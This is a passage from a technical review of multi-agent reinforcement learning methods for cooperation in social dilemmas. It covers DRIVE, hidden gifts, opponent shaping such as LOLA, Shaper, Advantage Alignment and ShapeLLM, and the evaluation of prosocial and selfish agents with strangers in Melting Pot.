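A fixed incentive can stop working when the rewards in a game change size. A payment of 2.5 for cooperating is enough in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma, where defecting gains at most 2. Multiplying the game's payoffs by ten leaves the dilemma the same, but defecting then gains up to 20 and the payment is too small. The short version of *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* points out that normalising returns does not help, because the ratio between the payment and the temptation stays the same. LIO has this problem too, since its incentives have a fixed maximum.

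The paper's protocol, DRIVE, bases incentives on differences between the agents' rewards. If an agent does at least as well as it expected, it sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward in the current training period minus the reward it was sent. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has given from its own reward.

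Suppose a player earns 5 by repeatedly exploiting a partner who always gets 0. The partner replies with 0 − 5 = −5, which produces the payoff swap in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. The full swap requires repeated exploitation. If the two had been cooperating, the partner's average payoff would be about 3, so its reply to a first defection would be about 3 − 5 = −2. That would leave the exploiter with about 3, the same as cooperating, and further defections would earn less as the partner's average fell.

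In tests on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and a 12-agent Harvest, DRIVE kept agents cooperating as rewards gradually increased, shrank or rose in steps. Under a fourth schedule, cooperation dropped briefly when rewards came close to zero. When rewards changed, LIO agents kept cooperating in a four-player Coin Game but cooperated much less in the other games. The figures for opponent-shaping algorithms come from earlier papers rather than new runs.

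DRIVE adds messages and changes every participant's reward. With two players, the total stays the same, but in larger groups it can change. If one agent earns 5 while three neighbours have earned nothing, the formula takes 5 from the first and gives 5 to each of the others, so the total rises from 5 to 15. As with LIO, agents then receive some reward that no other agent gave up.

The protocol also depends on agents following it honestly. The paper acknowledges that false replies could undermine cooperation, but argues that an agent gains no lasting advantage by failing to report its rewards. That argument is hard to accept in the two-player dilemma, where an exploiter who reports a reward of 5 ends up with 0, while one who stays silent keeps all 5. Agents with different owners would therefore need some way to enforce the protocol, as they would with a contract.

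### Gifts of things in the world

An agent can also give something that already exists in the game. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) studies a grid world with two agents, two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger reward if they both open their doors. The first agent to use the key therefore has to drop it so the other can pick it up. The gift is hidden because an agent that finds the key cannot tell whether the other left it there.

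Dropping the key is an ordinary action in this world, and no agent can send reward to another. The gift therefore adds nothing to the original game, and Khan and colleagues' objection does not apply. However, the task is not a social dilemma, because an agent that has opened its door has no further use for the key, and leaving it behind can only help both agents.

The task was still very hard to learn. Malenfant and Richards tested a range of standard algorithms, including several designed for teams, and all of them obtained the shared reward less often than agents acting at random. Most of the team algorithms learned to drop the key less often than random agents. An agent gets no reward for dropping the key until the other agent has found it and opened its door, which the other agent has not yet learned to do early in training.

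Telling agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When the researchers also showed each agent its own previous action, simple policy-gradient agents sometimes succeeded, but the other algorithms still failed. They then added a correction to the policy gradient to account for how the shared reward depends on a partner that is also learning. This correction made success more consistent without changing any rewards, but it requires the learner to know which part of its reward is shared.

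## Opponent shaping as the alternative

Malenfant and Richards left the rewards unchanged and corrected the agent's learning rule to account for its partner's learning. Opponent shaping takes this idea further by having an agent choose its moves in the original game to steer what the other agent learns. It can't give its partner rewards, so its moves are its only means of influence. Khan and colleagues prefer this approach to the methods they criticise.

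### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues designed LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, for a partner that is a naive learner about to take one gradient step. Instead of its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) at the two agents' current parameters, a LOLA agent tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next step, and α is the partner's step size. V₂ also depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can influence that step.

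For example, take the repeated dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Player 2 cooperates in each round with probability q. Player 1 cooperates with probability r if player 2 cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. Their long-run average payoffs are

V₁ = 1 + 4q − rq − rq²

V₂ = 1 + 4rq − q − rq²

Let q and r both be 0.5. If player 1 raises r to 0.6 while q stays at 0.5, player 1's payoff falls from 2.625 to 2.55, so a naive learner would lower r. But r also affects what player 2 learns. With α = 0.2, player 2's next step takes q to 0.6 if r is 0.5, and to 0.66 if r is 0.6. After that step, player 1 gets 2.92 with r = 0.5 and 2.98 with r = 0.6. A LOLA agent therefore raises r and becomes more reciprocal.

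This kind of shaping only works in games where players can respond to each other. It doesn't work in the one-shot dilemma, where defecting is better whatever the other player does, so nothing player 1 does can teach an exact-gradient learner to cooperate.

Two LOLA agents can learn tit-for-tat in the repeated dilemma, but the method has serious limitations. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) points out that a LOLA agent must know its partner's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of higher-order derivatives and considers only its immediate effect on the partner's update. When two LOLA agents play each other, each also wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner.

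### M-FOS and Shaper

Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) in 2022 to avoid these derivatives. An M-FOS agent finds out by trial and error how its behaviour affects a partner over many updates. As Khan and colleagues describe it, training consists of trials with the following steps:

1. The agent meets a new co-player, typically a naive learner.
2. They play one episode of the original game.
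3. The co-player updates its policy to increase its own return from an episode.
4. They repeat the previous two steps until they have played E episodes.
5. The shaping agent updates its parameters to increase J̄ = J₁ + J₂ + … + J_E, where each term is its own return in one episode.

A costly move in an early episode can therefore pay off later, once the co-player has learned from it.

The shaping agent plays a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode. The state is both players' current policies, the observation is what happened in the previous episode, and the action is the agent's policy for the next one. In M-FOS, an inner network plays the game, and an outer network outputs a set of numbers that adjusts the inner network's behaviour.

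Khan and colleagues' algorithm, Shaper, needs only one network. The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. Recurrent agents usually clear this memory after every episode, but Shaper keeps it until the end of the trial. The memory can therefore hold both what the co-player has done in the current episode, which Khan and colleagues call history, and how the co-player's behaviour has changed across episodes, which they call context. Shaper maximises the expected value of J̄ over the co-players it might meet.

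Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, a method that tries many slightly altered copies of a network and moves its parameters towards the copies with the highest J̄. When they trained M-FOS the same way, it earned 15.49 per episode in prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, compared with 7.42 when they used PPO.

### Shaper's results

Khan and colleagues paired each shaping agent with new naive learners. One of their baselines was the Good Shepherd, a simpler shaping method without memory. Each cell below lists the shaping agent's average reward, then its co-player's.

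| | Shaper | M-FOS | Good Shepherd | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, per episode | 22.44, 21.49 | 15.49, 23.88 | 16.16, 24.35 | 5.56, 5.56 |
| Finite prisoner's dilemma, per step | −0.1, −2.8 | −0.6, −2.3 | −1.0, −1.3 | −2.0, −2.0 |
| Coin Game, per episode | 4.63, −3.35 | 3.13, 2.27 | 5.44, −4.17 | 0.47, 0.26 |

In Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, Shaper got its co-player to cooperate by taking almost all the tokens early in a trial, especially the Defect tokens. The co-player earned some reward while carrying the remaining Cooperate tokens, and learned to collect more of them. They still cooperated only partly. Cooperate tokens eventually made up about 40 per cent of Shaper's pick-ups and 60 per cent of its co-player's.

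In the finite prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 0 for exploiting a cooperator, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for being exploited. Shaper's average of −0.1 means it exploited its co-player almost all the time. The co-player could have guaranteed itself at least −2 per step by always defecting, so its average of −2.8 can't come from an equilibrium of the original game. Shaper was taking advantage of how its co-player learned. The Good Shepherd earned the least of the three shaping agents, but it and its co-player had the highest combined reward.

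In the Coin Game, Shaper taught its co-player to prefer coins of the co-player's own colour and then took those coins itself. Shaper still picked coins of its own colour about a quarter of the time. Khan and colleagues suggest that without this occasional reward, the co-player would probably learn to defect. More training did not help the co-player, which averaged −4.84 after 5,000 episodes, while Shaper averaged 5.21. M-FOS and its co-player had a much higher combined reward than Shaper and its co-player.

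Shaper cooperates only as far as this increases its own return. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it won 0.9 per step out of a possible 1. In another test, the co-player stopped learning after two episodes, and Shaper then defected whether the co-player's fixed policy was to cooperate or to defect. Shaper may also not have found a way to exploit its co-player in the more complicated world of prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, since Khan and colleagues do not show that exploitation was impossible there.

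### Does shaping escape the objection?

The main argument for treating opponent shaping as an alternative is that it leaves the payoffs unchanged. The objective J̄ contains only extrinsic rewards, the co-player learns from its own extrinsic rewards, and neither agent gets a new action, so if the two end up cooperating, they do so in the game the researchers posed.

An agent's owner also has a selfish reason to use shaping. In all three games in the table, an owner whose agent faces a naive learner does better using Shaper than using a naive learner too. By contrast, an owner who adopts the cooperation bonus alone gets exploited.

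Shaper maximises its return over a whole trial, during which its co-player keeps changing, while a naive learner maximises its return from one episode. The co-player's learning rule is also part of the meta-game's transition rules. So Khan and colleagues' complaint about changed objectives and dynamics, if read strictly, applies to their own method.

If the co-player keeps learning while the agents are in use, Shaper's owner receives every reward that J̄ counts, including those from later episodes, whereas no owner receives an influence reward. This defence fails if the co-player's owner has finished training it, because Shaper then has no learning to shape, although Shaper's memory may help it detect this and adapt.

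The method also relies on assumptions about the co-player. Shaper trains against a long series of fresh naive learners, so its designer needs a simulation of how the co-player learns. Although the designer no longer has to choose by hand what to reward, they must decide what kind of learner the agent will meet.

Khan and colleagues also matched shaping agents against one another in prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, after training all of them with naive learners. Two Shapers earned 16.48 each, but Shaper and M-FOS earned only 7.32 and 5.08 against each other, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing. An owner whose agent will face Shaper would therefore do better to send a naive learner, which earns 21.49, than a second Shaper. This problem is much milder than the owners' dilemma over the cooperation bonus, because Shaper and its naive opponent earn almost the same. In the finite prisoner's dilemma,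 however, a naive learner is a bad choice against Shaper, and always defecting is safer.

Another weakness is that Khan and colleagues compared Shaper with naive learners and other shaping methods, but not with any of the influence, adherence, convention or gifting methods they criticise. Their experiments show that an agent without added rewards can do better than a naive learner, but not that shaping produces more cooperation than those methods. Yang and colleagues' comparison of LIO with LOLA suggests that it may not, since LOLA did about as well as LIO in the repeated dilemma but was much less reliable in Escape Room.

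### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, propose a method that needs neither long trials nor derivatives of the partner's update. It changes one quantity in the ordinary policy gradient, the advantage, which measures how much better an agent can expect to do after a given set of actions than it expected before them. If Aₜ is the agent's advantage at step t and Bₜ is its partner's, the agent learns from

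A*ₜ = Aₜ + βγ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …) · Bₜ

The expression in brackets measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, with more weight on recent steps. If they have gone well, the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out well for its partner, and if they have gone badly, actions that turn out badly for its partner.

For example, suppose two players in the 5, 3, 1, 0 dilemma have each been cooperating half the time, so that each expects 2.25 per round. Only immediate payoffs count, γ is 0.9 and β is 2. If both cooperated in the previous round, the agent's advantage in that round was 3 − 2.25 = 0.75. Suppose its partner cooperates again now:

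| Agent's move now | A | B | A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.66 |
| Defect | 2.75 | −2.25 | 0.02 |

The ordinary advantage is higher for defecting, but A* is higher for cooperating. If the partner had exploited the agent in the previous round, A* would be −1.98 for cooperating and 10.95 for defecting. Agents that Duque and colleagues trained in the repeated dilemma learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat.

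#### A learning rule or a new reward?

The formula closely resembles the Reciprocator's reward. Zhou and colleagues also multiply a record of past treatment by the current effect on the partner, but they call the result an intrinsic reward. Changing the learning rule and changing the reward are therefore less distinct than Khan and colleagues suggest in their objection.

Duque and colleagues give two arguments for treating their method as a learning rule. First, they derive the added term from the agent's own return, assuming that the partner's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the return the partner expects from it. Second, they prove that the term is zero when the players are already at a Nash equilibrium, because no action the players use is then better than average. The term therefore doesn't push players away from an equilibrium of the original game, including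 mutual defection. The proof doesn't rule out that learning could also stop at a point that isn't an equilibrium.

The weight β makes the first argument less convincing. In the derivation, β measures how strongly the partner responds to differences in expected return, but in the experiments the researchers chose its value for each game: 0.3 in the repeated dilemma, 0.25 in the Coin Game and 3 in a negotiation game. The method also needs an estimate of the partner's advantage, which Duque and colleagues obtain by training a network on the partner's rewards. Agents with different owners might not have access to each other's rewards.

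Duque and colleagues also argue that LOLA works by the same mechanism, but their proof leaves out part of LOLA's gradient. Agent 1's parameters affect V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) both directly and by changing Δθ₂, but the proof holds Δθ₂ fixed. In the example with r and q, player 1 raised r only because this changed player 2's next step, which is the effect the proof omits.

#### Comparison with shared rewards

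Duque and colleagues compared Advantage Alignment with agents that had changed rewards, a comparison missing from the evidence for Shaper. In their negotiation game, two agents divide items that they value differently, and each is tempted to claim everything. Standard PPO agents claimed too much and did badly against each other. PPO agents that learned from the sum of both players' rewards cooperated with each other, but standard PPO agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with copies of themselves and resisted exploitation by an agent that always claimed the maximum.

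### Shaping among many players

Shaping gets harder in larger groups because an agent often can't direct its response at one player. In the group dilemma from *Leading the Pack*, a player who cooperates gives up 1 and gives each other player 2. Suppose one of n players cooperates with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. If another player switches to cooperating, that probability rises by 1/(n − 1), which gives the player who switched an expected gain of 2/(n − 1). With two players, this gain is 2, which exceeds the 1 given up, but with five players it is only 0.5, so switching leaves the player worse off.

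However, if every player follows the same rule, all n − 1 others respond to the switch, and their responses are together worth 2 in the next round regardless of group size. A single shaping agent may therefore have little effect in a large group, even where many shaping agents together would have a large effect.

Duque and colleagues extended their formula to groups by replacing Bₜ with the sum of the other players' advantages. They tested this in Commons Harvest Open, a version of Harvest from Melting Pot in which seven agents can zap one another with a beam. During training, five copies of the current agent played with two earlier versions of it.

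In the tests, five copies of the trained agent shared the world with two greedy agents. On a scale where random agents score 0, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and no baseline scored above 0.94. The baselines included PPO agents with summed rewards and prosocial versions of two other algorithms, so this is some evidence that shaping can outperform prosocial rewards when greedy agents are present. But the score comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

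The agents' behaviour depended heavily on β:

- With β = 0.5, most runs produced greedy agents that ate apples as fast as they could.
- With β = 1, agents each guarded a bush, zapped any agent that approached and ate with moderate restraint. These agents had the best test scores.
- With β = 2, most runs produced agents that moved around the bushes and ate only some of the apples on each. They did best for the group as a whole, but greedy agents could exploit them.

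The best-scoring agents thus preserved the apples partly by dividing the commons into private plots. They defended these plots with a beam that was already part of the original game, much as the envious agents in Harvest used fines. Even so, choosing β gave the researchers considerable control over how cooperative the agents became, as choosing the weights does in an influence or prosocial reward.

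### Shaping between language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether language models can shape each other with a method called ShapeLLM. The models were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and chose each move by producing a single word or letter. A trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive model updated its parameters after every episode, and the shaping model updated only after the whole trial. The shaping model's prompt replaced a recurrent memory by listing the latest moves and how often each outcome had occurred so far.

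In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two naive models each got the mutual defection payoff of 1 per round. When a shaping model played a naive one, the shaping model got 3.96 and its partner got 0.10. As with Shaper, the partner could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. The shaping model cooperated often at first, then just enough to keep its partner cooperating, and finally even less. It also exploited partners that initially cooperated only about a quarter of the time, although it had to cooperate with them for longer first.

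The result was much better in the repeated Stag Hunt. Nine out of ten naive pairs settled on the safe option, and the average payoff was 1.30. With a shaping model, every pair learned to hunt together, and both players got about 3.96. This is the clearest case for shaping, because the game's payoffs were unchanged, both players gained, and hunting together is an equilibrium, so neither player has a reason to stop.

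To get mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaping model's payoffs so that mutual cooperation was its best outcome, which they compare to giving it an intrinsic reward. All the pairs then learned to cooperate. The naive partner got 2.86 per round under its original payoffs, and the shaping model got 5.88, including the increase in its payoff for mutual cooperation. Under the original payoffs, the shaping model would have earned about as much as its partner, which is less than it had earned by exploiting a partner.

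Shaping and added rewards can therefore be combined. An added reward can determine what outcome the shaping agent aims for, while shaping steers a partner with unchanged rewards toward that outcome. Khan and colleagues' objection still applies to the agent with the new payoffs. Those payoffs also need to be chosen carefully, because when Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaping model with the sum of both players' payoffs, the equilibrium shifted to one where the shaping model cooperated and its partner defected.

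### Cooperation without a separate shaping agent

Shaper and ShapeLLM need one agent that learns slowly and another that learns quickly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, argue that this division is unnecessary. Their agents use recurrent networks that can adapt to a partner within an episode without changing their parameters, which is called in-context learning. The same agent can therefore learn quickly within each episode and slowly across episodes.

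Weis and colleagues build on an explanation of cooperation by Meulemans and colleagues, who developed a method called learning-aware policy gradients in 2025. Like M-FOS and Shaper, it extends an agent's horizon over several of its partner's updates. The explanation has three parts:

1. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, which means getting it to cooperate while taking an unfair share of the reward.
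2. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperating more.
3. Agents therefore need to train with both kinds of partner. Naive learners give them a reason to learn extortion instead of always defecting, and other extorting agents turn that extortion into cooperation.

Weis and colleagues produced this mixture with in-context learners by training agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. Each agent played half of its episodes with another learning agent and half with randomly drawn fixed strategies that responded only to the previous round. Agents had to work out which kind of partner they faced from its moves. Each agent maximised only its own return.

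Weis and colleagues trained agents against each other and against fixed strategies, without telling them whom they were playing. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, whether they were trained with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, or with a new algorithm that plans using a learned model of the interaction. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were playing, the agents ended up defecting.

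They then tested the explanation step by step. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good response to each one within an episode. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, learned to extort it. When two extorting agents trained together, pairs using the new algorithm moved to cooperation. A2C pairs also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later collapsed into mutual defection.

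The objection, taken literally, does not apply to this method, because it adds no rewards, actions or rules and does not require agents to know each other's rewards or learning rules. But the researchers still choose the training partners, and this choice changes which strategies are worth learning. Always defecting is a good response to a partner that always defects, but not to a mixed group that includes strategies that reciprocate.

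The agents defect when they know whom they are playing, so their cooperation depends on uncertainty about their partners. If agents with different owners carried labels that identified them, this kind of training might not lead them to cooperate. Weis and colleagues tested this training only in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents see every move and each move is clearly cooperation or defection. In a world like Cleanup, an agent would first have to work out from a partner's movements whether the partner was cooperating.

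## Testing trained agents in the original game

Part of Khan and colleagues' objection is that a good score in a modified game is weak evidence of how the agents would do in the original one. Researchers can test this directly by training agents with an added reward or gift, then removing it and measuring the agents' extrinsic reward.

An intrinsic reward affects an agent only while it learns, so switching the reward off after training does not change the agent's behaviour. This makes testing without the reward easy to pass, and the collective returns reported for influence and adherence agents, which already exclude the intrinsic reward, cover only this easy test. Two harder tests are to let the agents keep learning from extrinsic reward alone and to pair them with partners who never had the added reward. Agents trained with a large cooperation bonus, for example, pass the easy test but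 fail both harder ones.

Gifts are different because agents can observe and respond to them. Removing gifts can therefore change what the agents do even after they have finished learning.

### Melting Pot's protocol

Melting Pot tests how well agents do with unfamiliar partners. Researchers first train a group of agents in one of its games. Agapiou and colleagues write that "anything goes" in training, as long as the agents never train with the test partners, so researchers may add rewards or show agents information that players normally lack.

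The agents then stop learning. Some of them, called the focal population, play the same game with background agents they have never encountered. Their score, the focal per-capita return, is the average reward the focal agents earn under the game's own rules, excluding any added rewards.

The tests come in three main forms:

- **Resident.** Focal agents are in the majority, and a few strangers join them.
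- **Visitor.** Focal agents are in the minority. In one test in Allelopathic Harvest, for example, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that plant green ones, and they have to accept a green field to do well.
- **Universalization.** Copies of a single trained agent fill every place in the game.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* illustrates the need for these tests with the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, so they must drive well in both cases. Khan and colleagues' objection is strongest in a similar situation, where each agent has its own owner and nobody controls the whole group.

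Melting Pot itself used shaped rewards to create some of its background agents. In one version of Harvest, pairs of agents have to share a room full of apples and guard its two entrances. The designers did not know how to train agents to trust each other in this way, so they penalized the background agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each agent then kept to its own half and guarded one entrance. The objection to shaping does not apply here, because these agents are part of the test and nobody presents their behaviour as a solution to the dilemma.

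### Prosocial agents among strangers

The 2021 experiments used three learning methods to compare selfish agents, which learned from their own rewards, with prosocial agents, which learned from the group's average reward. The results below come from the eight-player version of prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix and are for V-MPO, the method with the highest average score.

| Partners | Selfish | Prosocial |
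|---|---|---|
| The group they trained with | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| One visitor among seven unconditional cooperators | 21.3 | 6.0 |
| Six residents with two unconditional cooperators | 10.8 | 13.8 |
| Six residents with two defectors | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Four among four agents that seek out cooperators | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| One visitor among seven agents that retaliate after two defections | 33.3 | 10.1 |
| One visitor among seven agents that retaliate after one defection | 24.1 | 9.1 |
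| Copies of one agent | 7.2 | 18.3 |

The prosocial agents earned more than twice as much as the selfish ones in training, but they did better in only one of the six tests with strangers. The other two learning methods produced the same pattern. A researcher who looked only at training scores would have concluded that the prosocial reward worked very well.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* attributes such drops to exploitation. Prosocial agents learn only to cooperate because everyone they train with cooperates too, so defectors can exploit them. This explanation fits the test with two defectors, where the prosocial agents' average fell from 18.6 to 6.2, but not the visit to seven unconditional cooperators, where the prosocial agent earned only 6.0 although its partners rarely defected. One possible reason is that an agent that learns from the group's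 average also earns reward when other agents meet and play, so it has less reason to seek out partners itself. The 2021 paper describes this "lazy agent" problem in general but does not test whether it caused this result.

The selfish agents' high scores are not evidence of cooperation either, because a visitor among unconditional cooperators earns the most by defecting. The designers describe defecting as the right response in that case. Selfish agents earned 21.3 with these cooperators but only about 7 with each other. Melting Pot measures how well an agent does for itself and for other focal agents, so in some tests an agent scores well by exploiting the background agents. When researchers also measured the background agents' returns, those returns were higher on average with prosocial partners than with selfish ones.

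#### Stag Hunt

In Melting Pot's eight-player Stag Hunt, prosocial agents trained with a learning method called OPRE averaged 41.6 in their training group, compared with 29.5 for selfish agents. But when a single agent joined seven stag hunters, the prosocial agent earned 16.4 and the selfish one earned 34.1. The prosocial agent did worse even though a prosocial reward should be safest in a Stag Hunt, where hunting together is an equilibrium under the original payoffs.

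The equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained on shared reward will learn to find partners, collect the right tokens and start an interaction when the network depends on its own income. The payoff table leaves out these skills, and changing the reward can affect whether agents learn them.

#### Harvest

The results in Harvest depended on the number of background agents and the layout of the map. In the open version, selfish V-MPO agents stripped the patches and averaged 16.3 each, while agents that moved at random averaged 30.0 and prosocial agents averaged 65.7. When two greedy background agents joined, the prosocial average fell to 24.5, still above the selfish agents' 16.2. With six greedy background agents, the prosocial agents did slightly worse than the selfish ones, averaging 13.4 against 15.9.

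In another version, the apples grow in rooms that one agent can defend alone. An agent that controls a room gets all the apples that grow there later, so even a selfish agent has a reason to leave some unpicked. Selfish V-MPO agents averaged 99.4 in training, while prosocial agents averaged only 26.1. Dividing the commons into rooms had removed much of the conflict of interest, and the prosocial agents' shared reward seems to have made learning harder.

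Results varied most in the version with two entrances to each room. When fourteen prosocial agents faced two hostile strangers, they averaged 49.5, compared with 24.8 for selfish agents. When four prosocial agents visited twelve of the specially trained good partners, they averaged 4.6, compared with 35.1 for selfish agents. The prosocial agents had learned to work with one another but not with strangers, even strangers who were easy to work with.

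#### Cleanup

The prosocial reward did best in Melting Pot's version of Cleanup. Selfish groups earned nothing in training with any of the three learning methods, whereas prosocial V-MPO groups averaged 188.6 per agent. Prosocial V-MPO agents also outscored selfish ones in all six tests with strangers. In the two tests where they scored highest, they averaged 354.5 and 271.7, compared with 280.5 and 81.8 for selfish agents. A3C agents showed the same pattern. With OPRE, prosocial agents scored higher than selfish ones in three of the six tests and lower in the rest.

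These gains came under the original rewards and with partners from outside the training group, so they are evidence against a strong form of the objection, which holds that success in a modified game never carries over to the original game. An agent that has learned to clean can benefit itself and its companions when too few others in the population clean.

However, the prosocial V-MPO average dropped from 188.6 to 13.5 when copies of one agent filled every place. The agents had probably divided the work during training, with some cleaning and others eating, and a group does badly if every agent has learned the same job. Melting Pot is designed to penalize fixed roles because a designer can't always choose which agents end up together. A company that controls the whole group could keep the trained team together.

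#### The 2022 results

The 2021 figures come from one training run per game for each kind of agent, so chance could explain some of the differences. Agapiou and colleagues later tested a larger set of games and scenarios, with three runs each. Prosocial agents again did worse than selfish ones overall. They did best in Cleanup, in the open and two-entrance versions of Harvest, and in the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt in the Matrix.

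The last two results contrast with the earlier ones. The 2022 suite used different scenarios and added two-player versions of the Matrix games, and the researchers had also changed the agents. The simplest learning method ranked last of the three in 2021 but first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason was a component that rescales the agents' estimates of future reward. If a technical change like this can move a method from last to first, a single comparison of selfish and prosocial agents is weak evidence.

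Melting Pot's baselines also cover only one of the reward changes discussed so far. They don't include influence rewards, adherence rewards or gifts, so a researcher would have to run the same tests on those methods to learn how well they generalize.

### Mixing selfish agents with trained cooperators

Willis and colleagues mixed agents trained with and without reward sharing to check that their games were social dilemmas. The experiment also shows what happens when selfish agents enter a group that learned to cooperate through sharing. The cooperators had trained at the estimated self-interest level, handing over roughly 70 to 75 per cent of their rewards, and the defectors had trained on their own rewards. Neither group learned any further during the test, and the researchers ran 225 episodes for every mix of cooperators and defectors in a group of seven.

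In Harvest, the defectors usually took the last apple in a patch, while the cooperators held back. An agent always earned more with the selfish policy than with the cooperative one, however many others cooperated, but the group's total reward rose with each additional cooperator. An owner who could choose between the two trained agents and would not receive any shared reward should therefore choose the selfish one. If every owner did so, the group would be back in the original dilemma.

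In Cleanup, both kinds of agent cleaned the river, but the cooperators typically started when there was less waste. The group's total rose sharply when there were two cooperators instead of one, because one agent cannot clean faster than the river fills. A single well-trained cooperator may therefore achieve little if the others wait too long to clean.

This is good evidence that agents trained under an agreement to share can be exploited without it, but it is limited because each policy set came from a single training run. The agents also could not respond by learning, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly selfish behaviour would spread.

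In the negotiation game of Duque and colleagues, the agents with summed rewards had the same weakness. They did not retaliate when their partners claimed too much. They had never needed to, since neither player gains from such claims when both learn from the same total. This resembles the Melting Pot result for two defectors, but the cause is easier to see with only one partner.

#### Learning without the addition

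An invasion test with fixed agents doesn't show whether cooperation would last if the original group kept learning from extrinsic reward. One could test this by taking a cooperating group, returning the share of reward each agent keeps to 100 per cent, and continuing training. Willis and colleagues ran their training experiments in the opposite direction, from selfishness to sharing. Their mixed-group results suggest that restraint in Harvest would disappear, because an agent gets more reward by switching to the selfish policy however many others cooperate. Agents could still be slow to learn this if they rarely try the selfish policy.

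Earlier experiments provide partial evidence. Lupu and Precup's test with both beams switched off can't isolate the effect of gifts, because it also left the agents unable to defend the apples. In the one-shot Stag Hunt, removing the gift action would make little difference to agents that had already stopped giving, like those in Wang and colleagues' example run.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Stag Hunt on a grid, a partner trained under changed payoffs made hunting worthwhile for a newcomer playing under the original ones. This approach would not work in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where a newcomer does better by exploiting a cooperative partner.

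The version of influence rewards with messages would be worth testing. The policies that move the agents already learn from extrinsic reward alone, so a researcher could leave them as they are and remove the influence reward only from the speakers' training. If the agents kept sending useful messages and the collective return stayed up, the reward would have helped them find a convention they could sustain without it. If the messages became meaningless and the return fell, cooperation would have depended on the influence reward. Adding one standard agent to the group would show whether a free-rider could benefit from the messages without sending any of its own.

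### Why the scores are hard to compare

Scores from two studies of the same game may measure different things. *CoDreamer* (2024), a study of agents that communicate and learn a model of their world, used four Melting Pot games but replaced each agent's reward with the sum of everyone's and left out the tests with strangers. These choices suit its purpose of measuring cooperation within a team, but they remove any conflict between private and collective interest, so a high score there is not evidence for or against Khan and colleagues' objection.

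#### What counts as reward

The collective return may or may not include gifts. If an agent collects 100 apples and receives 40 free gifts, its return is 140 with the gifts, as Lupu and Precup counted them, and 100 without. Transfers that only move reward between agents don't change the total, but they do change how equal the agents' rewards look. For example, the full-time cleaner that Willis and colleagues recorded received only the reward that other agents shared with it.

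When giving incentives doesn't reduce the giver's own reward, a study should report the recipient's score both with and without them. The naive partner of an LIO agent, for example, appears to do well if its score includes the incentives, but exploited if it doesn't.

The meaning of a score also depends on which agents have the modification. When every member of a group learns with an added reward, the group's score measures how well these agents do with one another. That can differ greatly from what one of them would earn alone among strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two scores were 18.6 and 6.0. The focal per-capita return is similarly ambiguous. It averages over all the focal agents, so when there are several, they can raise it by helping each other. When there is only one, it is that agent's own return.

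#### Normalised scores

Melting Pot's raw returns vary widely between games, so researchers usually convert them to a common scale. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a study of entries to the Melting Pot contest, explains that the contest scales scores to the range of the 2022 baselines. A score above 1 means the focal agents did better than the best baseline, and a score below 0 means they did worse than the worst. Duque and colleagues instead describe a scale that runs from a random agent to an "exploiter", an agent trained for its own reward directly in the test scenario.

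The choice of scale can greatly change an agent's score. In the 2021 test in open Harvest with two greedy strangers, random agents averaged 10.1, exploiters 16.1 and prosocial V-MPO agents, which did best, 24.5. If random agents are set to 0 and exploiters to 1, the prosocial agents would score (24.5 − 10.1)/(16.1 − 10.1) = 2.4 and the selfish V-MPO agents about 1. If the worst agent is set to 0 and the best to 1, the prosocial agents would score 1 and the selfish ones 0.42.

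Exploiters are a poor upper limit in some social dilemmas because they learn selfishly. In one Cleanup scenario, Agapiou and colleagues found that the exploiter did no better than a random agent. The problem in the Coin Game is that random agents score so far below zero that every trained agent looks good by comparison, although none that Agapiou and colleagues trained had learned to cooperate.

A normalised score also doesn't show how an agent achieved it. Under a protocol that allows any kind of training, a shaped reward, a hand-written rule and an opponent-shaping method can all produce the same score. This is a limitation, but with respect to the objection it is also an advantage, because the protocol scores all of them on the original rewards.

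#### Runs and settings

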